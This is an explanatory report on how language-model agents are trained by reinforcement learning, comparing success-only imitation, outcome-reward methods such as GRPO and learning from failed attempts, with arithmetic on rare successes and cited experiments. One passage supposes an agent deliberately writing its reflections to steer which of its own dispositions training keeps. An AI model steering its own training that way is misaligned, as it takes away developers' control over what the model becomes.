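# Learning from failure and unrewarded experience in the training of general agents

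## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program that works at a task by choosing an action, seeing what follows, and choosing again. Developers build today's general agents out of large language models and improve them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks, a test or a judge scores the tries, and training adjusts the agent to score better. In the simplest version, the developer trains the agent to repeat the tries that worked and discards the rest. On a hard task nearly all tries fail, so training uses almost nothing of what the agent saw and did.

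One claim about the future of AI, which starts from that waste, is that no developer can train general agents competitively on success alone, so agents must also learn from their mistakes, from events that earn no reward, from their own estimates, from subgoals and from exploration. A bolder further claim is that an agent that learns in these ways gains some influence over what it becomes. Both claims are easy to state loosely because quite different training methods have overlapping names.

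### Attempts, scores and updates

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this later training with older work in which an agent began with random behaviour and had to discover everything by trial and error. A pretrained model starts with many abilities, and may well write a working program before anyone has rewarded it for one.

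Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. In Lambert's version of this example, three unit tests run the function on known inputs and check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. An attempt, also called an episode, a trajectory or a rollout, is one run at the task from start to finish, including everything the agent saw and did. The outcome reward is the single score given at the end, and the pass rate, $p$, is the probability that one attempt earns a 1. An attempt at this task is short, but an agent repairing a large program may read dozens of files, run commands and hit error messages for hours before it receives a single outcome reward.

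A policy gradient turns that number into a change of parameters. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model the action is the next token and the situation is all the text so far. The update has this shape:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, w \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

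The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The small positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weight $w$ measures how good the outcome was. A positive $w$ makes the action more likely, a negative $w$ makes it less likely, and a $w$ of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

Developers usually set $w$ to the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of several attempts at the same task. Say the coding agent makes four attempts and one passes. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. In the simpler algorithms, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the correct lines in a failing program along with the bug.

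### Three training rules

Success-only training changes an agent's parameters only by training it to imitate its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists several names for it, including rejection sampling with fine-tuning and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. For the coding agent, rejection sampling means drawing perhaps 10 to 30 programs, keeping those that pass, and training the model to reproduce them token by token, as if a person had written them. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with each improved model. The term goes back to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), where the "expert" was a search that looked ahead through a game, and a neural network learned to copy its moves. Language models can use expert iteration without the search, as in *Echo Chamber* (2025), where researchers drew 64 solutions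 to each school mathematics problem, removed duplicates and wrong answers, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated the process.

Expert iteration remains in use. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, used it to produce 12,225 chains of drafts and repairs. Of these, 4,960 met the standard, and the other 7,265 supplied no training examples.

Outcome-reward training also relies on the final score, but it makes failed attempts less likely as well as making successful ones more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, compares several attempts at the same problem, as in the example above, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four passes, its advantage becomes about +1.73, and that of each failed attempt becomes about −0.58.

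People confuse these two rules for a good reason: in one special case they coincide. Take REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Every failed attempt enters the update multiplied by zero and vanishes. What remains is a push toward the successful attempts, which is imitation. Russo gives the exact relation. If $\ell$ is the imitation loss on successful attempts, then for a model learning from its own fresh attempts

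$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

so the two updates point the same way and differ only in length. *Limite 1B* (2026) contains the same derivation. So does *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a qualification: because the pass rate differs from problem to problem, the combined update over many problems can point in a different direction.

Subtracting a baseline makes failures count explicitly but, as Lambert explains, leaves the expected update unchanged, because the baseline's contribution averages to zero over the agent's own actions. Even without a baseline, making the passing programs more likely makes the failing ones less likely, because probabilities sum to one. With unlimited fresh attempts and tiny steps, success-only training and plain outcome-reward training would therefore move the agent in the same direction on any one problem.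 They differ in practice because a developer has only a few attempts per problem and, since attempts are expensive, wants to take many steps on each batch.

The remaining rule, training that draws on unrewarded experience, uses information besides the final score. Unrewarded experience is anything an agent observes or does that earns no reward, such as the text of an error message, a file that turned out to matter, or the whole course of a failed attempt. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues, the agent tries a task and receives a score and written feedback. If it did badly, it writes a reflection on what to change, with earlier successful reflections to draw on, and tries again with the new reflection in view. The model is then trained to produce the effective second attempts when given only the original task. A score still helps to decide which second attempts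 to keep, but much of what the model learns comes from the failed first attempt.

Real systems blur these distinctions. *AuXSpec* fed a judge's reasons for rejecting a draft into the next round of repair, and used some accepted chains as examples of how to repair. A long attempt that ends in success can contain many mistakes, and a model that imitates it may learn both to make them and to recover from them.

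### Which criticisms hit which rule

The complaint about waste applies to success-only training. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, call the computation behind discarded attempts "wasted inference" and point out that hard problems may yield few successes to train on. Russo points out that the rule can also improve an agent very slowly. If an agent picks at random between two levers, one of which pays off 49.5 percent of the time and the other 50.5 percent, its successes come from both in nearly equal numbers. A round of imitating them therefore raises its success rate from 50 percent to only 50.005 percent, a hundredth of the available gain. But Russo also proves that success-only training, carried out exactly, never lowers the success rate.

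The benefit of also training on failures has to be measured, and it can be small. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several training rules on a mathematics model of 7 billion parameters, which began with an average of 23.6 percent on three benchmarks. Success-only training raised the average to 52.3 percent, or 56.1 percent with a correction for reusing older attempts, while GRPO raised it to 56.3 percent. Success-only training improved faster early on, then fell behind as the model's answers lost variety. In *Echo Chamber*, which used models of 150 million parameters, the success-only method, expert iteration, consistently did worse than PPO, another outcome-reward algorithm. The two methods were not compared on quite equal terms, since expert iteration went back to the original model in every round and PPO did not.

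Outcome-reward training uses failed attempts, but it can be unstable. The probability of a good attempt can rise no higher than one, while the logarithm of a bad attempt's probability can fall without limit. Le Roux and colleagues show that if a developer keeps training on old failures without safeguards, lowering their probability eventually ruins the model. Training on fresh attempts protects against this, because the model seldom repeats an attempt that has become improbable.

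Other criticisms apply to both of the rules that rely on the score. If every attempt in a batch fails, success-only training has nothing to imitate and GRPO computes an advantage of zero for every attempt, a problem called the zero-reward barrier. A developer can technically get around it by scoring failures −1 with no baseline, so that the parameters do change, but Xiong and colleagues found that training on problems where every answer was wrong could do significant harm. The score also carries little information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent whose code does not compile receives a 0 with no explanation and must try again, often thousands of times.

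Training on unrewarded experience avoids that last objection but provides no set standard for judging outcomes. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), separates two obstacles to learning by interaction: exploration, which is experiencing the right outcomes, and specification, which is knowing whether an outcome was good or bad. An outcome reward settles specification by stipulating which outcomes count as good. Without one, the developer or the agent must judge which lessons are worth keeping, and training can put a wrong judgement into the parameters as easily as a right one.

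### Training competitiveness

This report takes its definition of "competitively" in the claim from Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which assesses each proposal for competitiveness as well as safety. A training procedure is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing all of that lead. Such a procedure reaches a given ability with close to the resources that the best rival method needs.

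Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps this distinction and renames the training side "implementation competitiveness". A method can be competitive in one sense but not the other. If two companies build equally good coding agents but one spends fifty times as much on training, that company's product is competitive but its training is not. A cheap method whose agents stop improving early has the reverse problem.

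Hubinger's definition mentions a lead, so whether a method meets it depends on the developer's circumstances as well as on the method. A company with a two-year lead can keep it despite waste that would erase a two-week lead. The answer also depends on the alternatives. In 2020 Hubinger worried that reinforcement learning as a whole might not meet the definition, because new attempts are hard to collect and a model learns little from each one compared with ordinary language modelling. But Hubinger added that the greater ease of language modelling does not matter if developers cannot build anything powerful without reinforcement learning.

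### The argument in steps

With these terms the claim becomes an argument:

1. General agents must master long tasks at which they first succeed rarely.
2. Training on rare successes alone gains little per unit of compute.
3. The remaining experience holds usable information.
4. Some developer will use it.
5. Therefore, developers who do not use it will fall behind.

Swamy's thesis illustrates the difficulty in premise 1 with an agent that makes a series of left-or-right decisions. After $H$ decisions there are $2^H$ possible outcomes, more than a billion when $H$ is 30. If only a few are good, an agent choosing blindly will almost never reach one. Pretrained agents do not choose blindly, so the premise holds only if some tasks remain hard after pretraining.

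Premise 2 can be read narrowly, as a claim about training only on successes, or broadly, as a claim about training on the outcome reward alone. The obvious reply to the narrow claim is that developers already do more than that. DeepSeek-R1's recipe, as Lambert reports it, used rejection sampling for one stage, to build a set of about 800,000 examples, with reinforcement learning before and after. A critic of current practice therefore needs the broad claim, that training on the outcome reward alone gains little when success is rare, even if failures are included. This claim is stronger, and it can be tested with the arithmetic of rare success. It also changes what premise 3 has to establish, because "the remaining experience" then means whatever the score leaves out, rather than the failed attempts themselves.

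The important word in premise 3 is "usable". An error message contains information, but the premise also requires a method that can turn that information into better behaviour with a reasonable amount of resources.

Premise 4 is a forecast about people and companies. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make a forecast of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect a new generation of agents to become superhuman by learning predominantly from experience. The conclusion is primarily about training competitiveness, and whether competition forces this on developers is a separate question.

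The further claim is that such learning gives an agent influence over its own dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act, judge or pursue ends in certain ways across situations. Steps 1 to 5 do not establish this. Under outcome-reward training, an agent already affects what it becomes, because training can only strengthen behaviour the agent has tried, but the developer's test determines which behaviour that is. In the design of Shi and colleagues, the agent also writes the diagnosis that guides its second attempt, and training then builds the effective second attempts into the model, so the agent's current way of judging helps to select its future habits. "Influence" could mean only this side effect, which the agent neither foresees nor wants. It could also mean that an agent knows how its training works and writes its reflections so as to keep or change particular tendencies. Evidence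 for the side effect would not show that an agent influences its dispositions deliberately.

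## How little a rare success teaches

Read broadly, premise 2 is that training on the outcome reward alone gains little per unit of compute when success is rare. The size of the gain depends largely on the pass rate, $p$, and much of it can be worked out with arithmetic.

### Waiting for a success

Suppose an agent's attempts are independent, and let $E$ be the average number it makes up to and including its first success. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability $1-p$ that attempt fails, and the agent faces the same wait again. So

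$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

At $p = 0.001$, the average wait for a success is 1,000 attempts, but half of all waits end within 693 attempts and one in twenty lasts more than 2,990.

GRPO does not change the parameters when every attempt in a group fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a group of 16 at $p = 0.001$, that is about 98 percent, so the developer must run about 63 groups on average, or roughly a thousand attempts, to get one that changes the parameters. Larger groups are no more efficient, since a group of 160 is about nine times as likely to contain a success but requires ten times as many attempts.

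An agent can have a pass rate this low and still be fairly good at the work. If a task has $n$ steps, and the agent does each one right with probability $q$, then

$$p = q^n$$

If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 70 percent of the time, its pass rate is $0.7^{20}$, about 0.0008, so it needs about 1,250 attempts per success. If the agent carries on after its mistakes, a typical attempt gets 14 of the 20 steps right and scores 0. Small improvements at each step are valuable, since raising the per-step rate to 80 percent lifts the pass rate to 1.2 percent, and raising it to 90 percent lifts it to 12 percent.

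The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent can't recover from a mistake, but a coding agent often notices a failed command and fixes it. Still, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of the same form fitted data on agents doing research-engineering tasks. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so the agent's success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed on ten-hour tasks with probability $0.5^{10}$, again about 0.001.

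That now looks too pessimistic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. It also cites an analysis by Hamilton, in which the chance of surviving to time $t$ follows $\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, with $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A $\kappa$ of 1 would give Ord's original constant rate. With Hamilton's values, the agent in the example would succeed on between 0.4 and 6 percent of ten-hour tasks. But a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show how the risk changes within any one of them. If some tasks are harder than others, the average risk will appear to fall with length even when each task has a constant risk. So $p = q^n$ explains well enough why long tasks tend to have low pass rates, but it is not a reliable way to predict the pass rate of a particular long task.

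### How much information a score carries

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an agent can learn from a score. An observation that had probability $x$ carries $-\log_2 x$ bits, so a surprising observation carries more than an expected one. A pass has probability $p$ and a failure has probability $1-p$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a pass-or-fail score:

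$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

No training rule can get more than this out of the score. At $p = 0.001$ the limit is 0.011 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and another failure carries almost no information. Showing the agent the right answer instead provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, or about 10, if there is only one right answer and the agent would have given it with probability $p$.

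| Pass rate | Average attempts per success | Groups of 16 that all fail | Bits in a pass-or-fail score | Bits in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 85% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.011 | 10.0 |

In the last row of the table, the agent needs an average of 1,000 attempts to reach a success and receives 0.011 bits per attempt, or about 11 bits in total. It would have received roughly the same amount from seeing the right answer once.

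At a pass rate of one half, the score and the answer carry the same amount of information, and above one half the score carries more. But an agent that starts out bad at a task spends most of its training below one half. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, an agent that climbs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 passes through four stages of roughly equal compute. In the first three, each score carries less than a tenth of a bit.

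Rare successes also make the updates erratic. When $p$ is small, the number of successes in a batch of $N$ attempts typically differs from its average by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. A batch of 1,000 attempts at $p = 0.001$ has a 37 percent chance of no successes, a 37 percent chance of exactly one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Reducing the typical variation to a tenth of the average takes about 100,000 attempts at this pass rate, compared with 100 when the agent passes half the time. GRPO amplifies the update from a rare success because it divides by the standard deviation. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. Training then strongly reinforces everything in that one attempt, including phrasing that had nothing to do with its success.

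These figures are per attempt, and attempts have been getting longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated the information a model gets per token. In pretraining, every token of text is a right answer. It carries at most about 16 bits at the start, when the model has no idea which of its tens of thousands of tokens comes next, and about 3 bits for most of the training. A 2025 reasoning model wrote more than 10,000 tokens before it received one pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit, so it got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

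Those figures assume the best case, since a score carries a full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time, as Ord notes in a footnote. At a success rate of $p = 0.001$, an agent that writes a million tokens per attempt would get one bit for every 88 million tokens. Ord cautions that the numbers are ceilings and that a model may learn less from a page of text than the page contains. He also notes that partial credit can put more than one bit into a score, and that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment.

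### The barrier in real training runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook organised around failed training runs, describes Verma's first serious run, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. (A step is one round of generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model.) Verma had picked a task far beyond the model's reach and provided no easier version to start from, so every attempt failed and the gradient was zero throughout, even though the run had no bug. Verma now probes a task before training on it, with a stopping rule set in advance to change the task if the first attempts bring no reward and no mixed groups.

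A different algorithm would probably not have saved the run. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the zero-reward barrier also stops REINFORCE and two newer algorithms, RLOO and MaxRL. Algorithms differ in how heavily they weight a rare success. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports that plain REINFORCE maximizes the success probability $p$, while rejection sampling maximizes approximately $\log p$ and GRPO approximately $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. At $p = 0.001$, the slope is 1 for REINFORCE, 1,000 for rejection sampling and about 16 for GRPO. Rejection sampling and GRPO therefore give hard problems much more weight than REINFORCE does, but the extra weight has no effect until an attempt succeeds.

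A developer also cannot tell an impossible problem from a merely difficult one after only a handful of failures. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may be able to solve a problem within 256 tries and still fail all eight of its training attempts. If the true pass rate is 1 in 256, all eight attempts will fail 97 percent of the time. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows the effect on 100 computer-generated counting problems. A model of 4 billion parameters left 20 of them unsolved after eight attempts at each, but only five after 192 attempts at each.

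Most real training sets mix problems of many difficulties, and there the barrier tends to waste compute rather than prevent learning. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, found that only 16 percent of groups produced any gradient under outcome rewards. The other 84 percent used compute without changing the parameters, yet the training still worked. Verma nearly cancelled a healthy run, which was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, because about 70 percent of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The model was learning steadily from the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48.

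Problems that a model almost never solves can still hold back training considerably. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the "dead zone", and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of a set of hard problems even with 16 tries at each. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated at −0.86 with the model's performance across training checkpoints. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will both fail more problems outright and score lower, regardless of the gradients.

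Developers know this and choose tasks accordingly. Practitioners routinely discard tasks with a pass rate of zero or 100 percent, according to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026). This is sensible, but it means that many published successes of outcome-reward training come from tasks selected for a workable pass rate.

### The objection: few bits, but the right ones

Outcome-reward training is often very fast on language models, although the count of bits alone would lead one to expect it to be hopelessly slow. Another of Verma's runs used GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The model, again of 4 billion parameters, improved from 81.7 percent to 93.0 percent in 50 steps.

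Other experiments show how little information such gains need. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could provide at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Freezing the original model and training only an add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, provided at most 5.3 million bits.

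In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, on top of a model with 7 billion. Training them with GRPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent.

The count of bits also seems to predict the wrong winner when outcome-reward training is compared with imitation. A model that imitates its own successes has a target at every token, while outcome-reward training gives it one score per attempt, so imitation should win easily if signal per token were what mattered. Chaudhry compared imitation with GRPO, an outcome-reward method, using the same problems and the same checker, and made 27 trial runs to find the best settings for imitation but none for GRPO. GRPO still scored higher, by 8.4 points on easy problems,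 9.2 on a mixed set, and 10.9 on a set restricted to problems that the model sometimes solved. On the mixed set, the score on new problems rose from 67.3 percent before training to 69.6 percent with imitation and 78.8 percent with GRPO.

The first part of the objection's explanation for these results is that nearly all the information in an outcome reward concerns the task. Morris and colleagues argue that $k$ attempts at a problem bring at most $k$ bits, but only what helped the agent succeed correlates with the reward. Over many fresh attempts, the useful information accumulates and the rest cancels out. A worked solution contains far more information, but most of it is about wording, and imitating the solution gives a model no way to separate out the parts that mattered. Pretraining has the same weakness on a larger scale, since predicting the next word of a web page is relevant to any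 particular task only by accident.

The other part of the explanation is that pretraining has already done most of the learning. It has raised the pass rate on many tasks enough that a score carries a good fraction of a bit, and it has left the model so close to competence that a few well-aimed bits are enough. On this view, reinforcement learning could never teach a model English, but it doesn't have to, because the model has already learned English in pretraining.

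### How far the objection succeeds

The comparison with imitation is the weaker evidence. When a model imitates its own successful attempts, it trains on text it wrote itself, and the only new information is which attempts passed, which comes from the same scores that outcome-reward training uses. Imitating its own successes therefore gives the model no more information about the task than outcome-reward training does. The figure of 3 bits per token applies only to text written by other people, so counting bits gave no reason to expect imitation to do better here.

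GRPO's lead also depends on how often the developer draws new attempts for the model to imitate. In Chaudhry's main comparison, the model imitated attempts drawn once, before any training, while GRPO drew new ones at each of its 300 steps. Drawing new attempts for imitation in each of three rounds reduced GRPO's 10.9-point lead by 3.2 points. Xiong and colleagues, who drew new attempts throughout training, had found almost no difference between GRPO and a corrected form of success-only training.

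The claim that the bits are well aimed holds up better. Chaudhry repeated the GRPO run on the mixed set with two altered rewards. The original run, which rewarded correct answers, ended at 78.7 percent accuracy. Rewarding any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, left the model at 63.7 percent, a little below where it began, and random rewards lowered it to 47.7 percent. These are single runs, but the differences are large. The scores were measured with the model always writing its most probable next token. When it sampled its answers more freely, rewarding any clearly stated answer raised its accuracy from 42.5 to 60.3 percent, so part of some reported gains probably comes from tidier formatting.

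The information in these rewards mostly makes a model more reliable. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. When the token limit was tight, finishing on time accounted for 82 percent of the change. Of 121 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, the starting models solved 87 when Yang gave them 56 more tries at each.

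Chaudhry's model shows the same pattern. Before training, it could solve 98 percent of a sample of 100 test problems if it had 64 tries at each. After GRPO that figure was essentially unchanged, at about 96 percent, while the accuracy of a single attempt had risen from 42.5 percent to more than 70. If training mainly has to make a model do regularly what it already does occasionally, a few kilobytes of scores may well be enough. But Yang cites work reporting that prolonged training also enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

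The experiments behind the objection come from the upper part of the table, where scores are informative, so they are weak evidence about the bottom row. The available evidence on that row supports the original argument. In one of Yang's own experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on physics problems that it almost never solved. Rewards raised its pass rate on a problem only after it had solved that problem at least once.

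A low starting probability can also send training in the wrong direction. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that in a simple model of multi-step reasoning, whether training succeeds depends on how likely the starting model is to choose the correct operation at each step. If that probability is too low, faulty chains of reasoning that happen to end in the right answer can receive enough reward to become dominant. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 solves a problem properly and one in 100 reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Training then reinforces faulty reasoning in ten of every eleven rewarded attempts.

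Outcome rewards can work well even when success is fairly rare. Chaudhry classed a problem as hard if the starting model solved it at most once in eight attempts. GRPO on the mixed set raised the score on 100 new hard problems from 29 to 58 percent, and these problems accounted for most of its total improvement. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since at a pass rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The argument that outcome rewards are inefficient is strong when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but much weaker when one in ten does.

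Even with a good pass rate, a model may still improve little. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a model of 27 billion parameters on 1,516 simulated working environments. Its pass rate on separate test tasks began at 37.6 percent, where a score carries nearly as much information as it can. The rate then stayed between 38.3 and 41.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, while the reward on the training tasks kept rising. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a coding model, one of which had first been trained on examples. On real software issues, the plain version improved from 31.9 to 35.9 percent and the version trained on examples from 35.2 to 43.0. The second gain is about twice the first, although a score carries almost the same information at both starting points. The researchers attribute the difference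 to how widely the better-prepared model already searched for solutions. $H(p)$ sets an upper limit on what an agent can learn from a score, but it does not predict how much of that the agent will learn or how well it will carry over to other tasks.

A general agent's pass rate drops into the bottom row when the task is long enough. On the rough model $p = q^n$, an agent that gets 70 percent of steps right falls to one success in a thousand at about 19 steps. At 90 percent per step this happens at about 66 steps, and at 99 percent at about 687. Better pretraining therefore lets the agent handle longer tasks, but its pass rate still becomes this low if the task is long enough. Beyond that length, a developer who has only the final score must either wait for a chance success or raise the pass rate first, for instance by starting the agent on easier versions of the task.

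## What failed attempts teach

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, nearly all of the agent's experience comes from failed attempts. Premise 3 of the argument is that experience contains usable information beyond the score. Testing this on failed attempts requires distinguishing between what an agent already learns from a score of 0 and what it could learn from the steps that led to that score.

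### How a failure enters the update

Let $p$ be the share of successes in a GRPO group. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A success is $1-p$ above the average and a failure is $p$ below it, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

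With 1 success in 16, $p$ is 1/16. The success gets $\sqrt{15}$, about +3.87, and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{15}$, about −0.26. The fifteen small penalties add up to −3.87 and exactly balance the reward. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which, as the formula in *SPPO* (2026) shows, is slightly larger. The advantages are then +3.75 and −0.25.)

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) rewrites the same update in a form that makes the role of failures clearer. Suppose $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed. Let $\bar g_{\text{success}}$ be the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar g_{\text{failure}}$ the same for the failed ones. The update is

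$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar g_{\text{success}} - \bar g_{\text{failure}}\right)$$

Failures serve as a baseline for judging successes. If a coding agent begins every attempt by reading the same file, that step contributes equally to the average over successes and the average over failures, so it cancels, leaving what the successful attempts did differently. With 1 success in 16 attempts, the average over failures is fairly steady, but the average over successes is a single attempt, including whatever it did by chance. Collecting more failures doesn't make the average over successes any steadier.

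Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out that GRPO penalises failures heavily when the model usually succeeds and lightly when it usually fails. The weight on a failure is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the group's success rate. A single failure alongside 15 successes gets an advantage of −3.87, and the penalty shrinks as successes become rarer. If the whole group fails, every reward equals the average and the update is zero, which is the zero-reward barrier. Each failure therefore counts least on hard tasks, where failures are most common.

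### What a penalty leaves open

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty lowers the score of the token the model chose and raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability each already had.

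Suppose a model gives 60 percent to wrong answer A, 30 percent to wrong answer B, and 10 percent to the right answer. It answers A and is penalised. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, a step of size 1 lowers A to about 50 percent and raises B to about 38 percent, but raises the right answer to only about 11 percent. B gains most of the probability that A loses because it started with more probability than the right answer. If the right answer had started at 30 percent and B at 10, the same penalty would have raised the right answer to about 38 percent.

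A penalty's usefulness depends on the probabilities the model already assigns to the alternatives. With two possible answers, one of them right, ruling out one identifies the other as correct. With 1,000 equally likely answers and only one of them right, ruling out a wrong answer improves the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999, whereas a single success identifies the right answer.

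Penalties are also gentler than they sound. Penalising a failed solution hardly disturbs the model's grammar, because under the same formula a token with a probability of 99 percent is pushed about a twenty-fifth as hard as one at 50 percent. Penalties for a mistake also stop once the model stops making it, whereas success-only training keeps reinforcing a solution the model has already mastered, which makes every alternative less likely, including other correct solutions.

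### Successes only, failures only, or both

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model. They trained it on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. One version learned only from its successes, one only from its failures, and others from both. The scores below show the percentage of problems each version solved at least once in the given number of tries. AIME 2025 is a much harder math competition.

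| Trained on | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model that never received a reward for a correct answer nearly matched GRPO in single-try accuracy and kept all of its starting ability over 256 tries. Training on successes alone also improved single-try accuracy, but the starting model overtook the trained one once both had four tries. The AIME results over many tries are less solid than they look, because the competition has 30 problems and the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is only two of them.

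A second experiment switched off Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Penalising failures raised its single-try score on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reached with the mode on. Training on successes did not improve the score. The model already had the better way of solving problems, and penalising failures should work best in that situation because it removes bad alternatives.

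Failure-only training is equivalent to success-only training with a baseline of 1 subtracted from every reward. A baseline does not change the expected update, so these differences must come from practical details, chiefly the small number of attempts. Success-only training learns from each success and failure-only training from each failure, so the method that learns from the more common outcome has the noisier update. If each attempt contributes an update of similar size, the variance of the failure-only update is roughly $(1-p)/p$ times that of the success-only update, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This ratio is about 0.6 at the starting model's 63 percent on MATH, so failure-only training is less noisy there, but it is about 1,000 at $p = 0.001$. This would explain why failure-only training did so well on problems that the model could already mostly solve, and it suggests that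 the result would not carry over to problems that a model almost never solves.

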